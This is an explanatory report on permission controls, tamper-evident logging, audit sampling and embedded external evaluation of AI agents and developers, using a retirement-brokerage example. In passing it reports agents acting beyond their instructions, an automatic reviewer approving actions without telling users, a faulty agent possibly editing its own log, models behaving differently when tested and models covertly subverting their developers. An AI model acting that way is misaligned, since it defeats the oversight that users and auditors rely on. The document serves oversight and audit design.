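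A sub-agent may not be able to tell what the user wanted. Anthropic found that inside a sub-agent the parent's instruction replaces the user's message, so every task looks as if the user had authorised it. Its coding agent therefore checks the task before handing it over, when the system can still compare it with the user's words. It checks the sub-agent's actions again when the work comes back, in case something the sub-agent read misled it. The second check only adds a warning to the results and doesn't discard them. That is reasonable for a draft program, but a warning would come too late for a completed trade.

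These controls depend on one organisation running all the agents. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation loses this control when its agents deal with agents that others run. If the brokerage's agent asks another company's agent for research, the brokerage can limit what its own agent sends and how the answer is used, but it needs the other company's agreement to set the other agent's permissions or inspect its memory.

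### What existing systems provide

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 agent permission systems that let permissions vary from user to user. The table shows how users state their rules. One system is counted twice because it offers two methods.

| How users state their rules | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| In plain language | 6 |
| By choosing from fixed options, such as "always", "once" or "never" | 5 |
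| They don't, because the software predicts the rules from the task or its context | 5 |
| By labelling data as private or public | 3 |
| As rules in a set format | 2 |
| As program code | 1 |

Twelve of the 21 systems enforce the rules predictably, either through ordinary software or by asking the user. Most of the others have an AI model judge each action or write the code that does so, which makes the result less certain. Michael and Roesner found no system that combines little work for users, mathematically precise rules and predictable enforcement. Nor had anyone formally proved that any system's enforcement code works correctly. Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allow it only between sessions, so a saver could not use it to stop an agent in the middle of a trade.

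The two researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode and Codex all relied at least partly on asking the user. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controls a remote browser and offered no way to set permissions for it.

Some settings were misleading. When Claude was set to "Needs approval", an automatic reviewer sometimes approved creating an email draft without telling the user. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. In Claude Cowork, old sessions kept their permission to read or delete files, and a user who reopened one could not revoke that permission within the app. Codex had a clear switch for automatic review, off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session. These products change quickly, so some of the faults may be gone.

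The survey's categories cover how users state rules and how software enforces them, but none covers conflicts between an agent's roles. A brokerage that wanted to give the retirement agent the permissions in the table would probably have to add the separation rules itself.

### How often people approve

Many permission systems depend on a person answering a prompt, and the person usually says yes. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably safe.

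Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

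Other studies found similar behaviour. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, though better code may account for some of the shift. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of the 16 users in its experiment had previously chosen "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

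One response is to have software answer most of the permission prompts. Anthropic made automatic review the default for many users of its coding agent in August and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. The reviewer is a monitor from the same developer as the agent. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the cases it missed, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

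Asking users fewer, better questions may also help. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is unsafe, but they are at least reading it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most prompts in current products show only a raw command, which many people cannot judge. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) adds that fewer prompts improve security only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter, since approval protects only against the effects that users are asked about.

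This favours showing the saver one prompt for the whole move rather than one for each order. The prompt should show both funds, the amount, the fee and her target split. If she wants to give lasting permission, the system could attach a boundary to it, as the design in *Options, Not Clicks* does. For example, she might allow moves of up to $1,000 between the two funds and still approve anything larger herself.

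### Influence without tools

A permission system controls which tools an agent uses, but it has much less control over the effect of the agent's advice. The advisor's spending limit in the table is $0, but the saver could still move all her money on its recommendation. If the agent recommended five moves of $10,000 each and she approved them at the 97% rate in Anthropic's data, she would move about $48,500 on average. She may well take more care over her savings than programmers take over routine commands. But people in the drone experiments often deferred to a machine's advice on whether to fire a missile, so high stakes do not guarantee an independent decision.

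The brokerage can narrow the advice by restricting the agent to a list of approved funds, limiting how many moves it proposes each month, and denying it access to the firm's sales plans. The agent could still give bad advice within those limits, such as recommending that the client sell all her stocks after a bad week. The practitioners interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* had the same problem with execution, when agents stayed inside the folders they were allowed to use but did more than the practitioners had asked.

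Permissions also don't help when an agent fails to act. If stocks grew to 85% of the saver's account and the agent recommended nothing, the permission system would have no request to refuse, because the agent would not have used a tool.

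## Audits of an agent with several roles

An audit can find problems that a permission system cannot block, such as bad advice that stayed within the agent's limits or a recommendation the agent should have made but didn't. It cannot prevent the trades it examines, but it can expose a fault before that fault harms many more accounts. The findings depend partly on whether the auditor examines single acts, the AI system or the whole organisation.

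### The act, the system or the organisation

An auditor who examines individual acts takes entries from the log and judges each one against the rules for the role the agent was performing. She would check, for example, that the orders at 09:11 matched the move the saver had approved. This catches individual mistakes, but it can miss a fault that shows only across many accounts, such as the agent often being slow to pick up changed plans.

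To test the system, she could give the agent an invented client whose plan changed yesterday and see which plan it used. That would find the fault before it cost anyone money, but it would not reveal that the compliance officer had stopped reading the monitor's alerts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished AI model shortly before its release is similarly limited, because some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally, and many depend on the procedures and controls around the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

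An audit of the organisation covers those procedures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, took this approach with several developers in the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It calls the exercise "entity-based rather than model-specific" and designed it to be repeatable at intervals rather than tied to each new release. The developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The weakness of this approach is that an organisation can have good procedures on paper while its agent makes bad trades.

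A company can also overlook part of its own business, as Anthropic did. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors gave feedback on the models. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. An auditor reviewing the models' actions would have found no flagged entries to examine, and anyone testing the filters elsewhere would have found them working. Anthropic also missed the gap in its company-wide risk report in February 2026, because it had not considered these platforms a source of risk.

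An auditor should therefore start with the organisation, listing every place where it runs the agent, then test the system and sample its actions. Such an audit covers only one organisation, so the brokerage's auditor might also need records from the company whose research agent supplied a wrong price.

### What the log should record

A log can serve all three kinds of audit if each entry has the six fields below. The table shows their values for the cancellation at 09:12.

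| Field | Entry at 09:12 | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Role claimed | Executor | Whether the action belongs to that role |
| Permission used | Cancel its own orders | Whether the role includes that permission |
| Instruction followed | The saver's 09:10 approval, and the rule that the price stay within 1% of the value of the fund's holdings | Whether the agent did what it was told |
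| Model version | The version of the model and of its instructions | Whether errors began with an update |
| Approver | None required | Whether the right person approved, and how many other approvals they gave that day |
| Outcome | $5,000 order cancelled, $5,000 left in cash | Whether the result matches the agent's report |

An auditor can judge a single act by reading its entry, study the system by comparing entries from before and after a model update, and study the organisation by grouping entries by approver. Grouping entries could show, for example, that one officer approved 400 reports in an afternoon, even if no single entry looked wrong.

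The log should also record each scheduled check that led to no action, along with the figures the agent saw. If stocks had reached 85% of the account and the agent recommended nothing, the auditor could then tell whether the agent had checked the account without raising the issue or had not checked it at all.

The agent must not be able to edit any of this, because the log is evidence about the agent. A faulty agent might "correct" an entry to agree with its out-of-date plan, and an attacker who had taken control of it could erase the traces. The permission software should write each entry as the action passes through it, copying the original instruction and not the agent's summary. To expose later changes, the software can store a fingerprint with each entry:

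hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's fingerprint, and H is a function that turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to forge. Changing one entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. If the brokerage sends the latest fingerprint to its auditor every night, the brokerage can't quietly rewrite the log either. SEC rules already require brokers to keep electronic records either in a form nobody can overwrite or with a trail of every change.

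Fingerprints protect only what the software recorded, so they would not have helped with Anthropic's gap, where one setting controlled both the safeguard and the record of what it caught. The log should run separately from the controls it covers, so that switching off a control creates an entry.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers each to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial firms keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

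The Act mostly doesn't specify what the log must contain. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The last item resembles the approver in the table, but Article 12 doesn't mention the role an agent was filling or the permission it used. It also doesn't expressly bar a system from changing its own log.

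A provider could voluntarily add the missing fields, and an agent's log would then probably satisfy the Article. But the logging duties, like the Act's other high-risk duties, have not taken effect yet, and they would probably not cover the retirement agent. Six months is also a short time to keep logs about retirement savings, since an unsuitable fund may take years to do visible harm. Gardhouse and colleagues worry more broadly that intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to watch agents effectively and intervene when necessary.

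### How many entries to check

Software can check every role against every permission, but a person has to read what the agent wrote to recognise some violations. An agent crosses a role boundary when it does one role's work while filling another. For example, the monitor is allowed to send reports, but a report that urges the saver to buy a different fund is advice.

If a share p of entries cross a boundary, the probability that a random sample of n entries contains at least one of them is:

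1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of log entries are wrong, a random sample of 149 has just over a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹). This hardly changes whether the log has 10,000 entries or 10 million, so sampling a fixed percentage can mislead. Under the 5% minimum in the later phase of Utah's prescription pilot, a month with 200 renewals would need only ten reviews. If four of the 200 renewals were wrong, the ten reviews would have only about a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

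An auditor who samples 149 entries from the whole log can still learn very little about one role. Suppose the brokerage's agents make 10,000 entries in a month and 2% of the entries in each role cross a boundary.

| Role | Entries | Entries that cross a boundary | Average number in a joint sample of 149 | Chance that the sample includes a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 8,000 | 160 | 119 | 91% |
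| Executor | 1,800 | 36 | 27 | 42% |
| Monitor | 200 | 4 | 3 | 6% |

The auditor would probably find a problem with the advice but learn almost nothing about the monitor, which the firm relies on to catch the other problems. She needs a separate sample for each role. Samples of 149 entries each are enough for the advisor and the executor, and 105 are enough for the monitor because that is more than half of its entries.

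These numbers hold only if she recognises every crossing she reads. If she misses half of them at random, the sample has to grow to 299 entries. A larger sample doesn't help if she always misses the same kind of crossing, and this is a particular risk when the reviewer is an AI model that shares the agent's errors. Finding no crossings in 149 entries suggests only that the rate is probably below about 2%.

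Random samples also often miss rare disasters. If one trade in 10,000 is ruinous, an auditor must sample about 30,000 trades to have a 95% chance of seeing one, so she should also check every trade above a certain size. She should draw the sample herself, because a firm that chooses the entries can leave out the bad ones.

### When AI developers use their own models as assessors

AI developers have a version of the saver's problem, because their models do some of the research and also assess it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The ratings behind the estimate came from Anthropic's own models.

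The models' ratings could be wrong in both directions, so people need to check both the work rated as led by Claude and the rest. If they found that Claude had not led 30% of the first group but had led 2% of the second, the corrected share would be 0.26 × 0.70 + 0.74 × 0.02, or about 20%. The rise since February is better evidence than the exact level, as long as the same raters judged both months by the same standard, because a constant bias would affect both figures.

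METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. This fits with Claude doing a large share of the work, but it doesn't confirm the 26% figure, because AI can speed up research without leading it.

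Anthropic also used a model to investigate the gap in its biological filters. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 read every message sent during the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke misuse, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

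Reading all 62 was a good check on the most worrying group. The sample of 30 was a weaker check, because at least 35 of the 378 transcripts would have to be bad for it to have a 95% chance of including one. Neither check covered the transcripts Sonnet 5 had passed, so staff would have to read a random sample of those to find problems it had failed to flag.

The clearest reason for using a model here is the volume of material. Reviewing about 133 million exchanges at a minute each would have kept more than 1,000 people busy for a year. People are also not always better reviewers, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed. Confidentiality is probably another reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A developer's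 own model can read such material without it leaving the company.

### Two reviews of one risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allows a rare comparison between a model's review of its developer and an outsider's. Anthropic gave an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the report's draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Misalignment means a model pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The review took 24 minutes, The Next Web reports, and opened with a note that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's claims about Claude models.

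The model found the section candid and largely faithful but also made criticisms, which Anthropic published. It judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some test material had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an especially informative incident when it could have given a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but left the first two largely unaddressed for lack of time.

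METR's reviewers were harsher about the same section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

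The two reviews don't contradict each other. The model had to judge whether the draft matched the company's records, while METR asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and a draft can accurately reflect weak evidence. The comparison suggests that a developer's model can help find omissions, especially with access to records that outsiders lack, but it is not evidence that such a model can judge its own safety. METR's review was also limited, because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and tested none of the claims directly.

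### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic has since expanded outside access, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team on 15 October 2026. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report. The terms of the earlier review allowed Anthropic to block publication, although it made no redactions.

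OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four outside groups, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the terms vary.

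| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some researchers | A handful of models and selected tests, with more at OpenAI's discretion |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
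| Publication | METR publishes, with no veto | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings, including those on unreleased models.

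Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme much more restrictive than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily.

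Even when an auditor has broad access, the public may not see the evidence. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that they are relying on METR's judgement.

Access to private documents still made a difference. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the private version, Anthropic called a speed-up above two plausible, although it thought its estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR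 agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. An auditor with only the public report could not have made that comparison.

### Independence, funding and the law

Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. This arrangement makes the last criterion difficult to meet, and company auditors have long had a similar conflict. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

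An evaluator can also be too close to the company it evaluates without being paid by it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answers no, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR could address the social ties by choosing its team carefully, and its criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is some evidence of independence in practice. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR lacks the protection of a government bank examiner, whom the bank can't dismiss.

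Illinois has partly addressed this with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Because the law requires them, a developer can't end outside scrutiny simply by ending a contract. California's and New York's laws rely mainly on developers' own published frameworks and reports.

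The auditors will still need something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is more advanced than the science supports, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standard claims that an outsider could test. Cotra wants more of the evidence made public so that such standards can develop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims.

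One claim in Apollo's pilot is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An auditor could test part of that claim by sampling logs, but if attempts occurred in one session in 10,000, she would need to examine about 30,000 sessions and recognise an attempt when she saw one. A testable claim for a brokerage could be much simpler, such as "no agent reviews a trade that it placed". SB 315 doesn't require the brokerage to have anyone check this claim, because it covers only large frontier developers.
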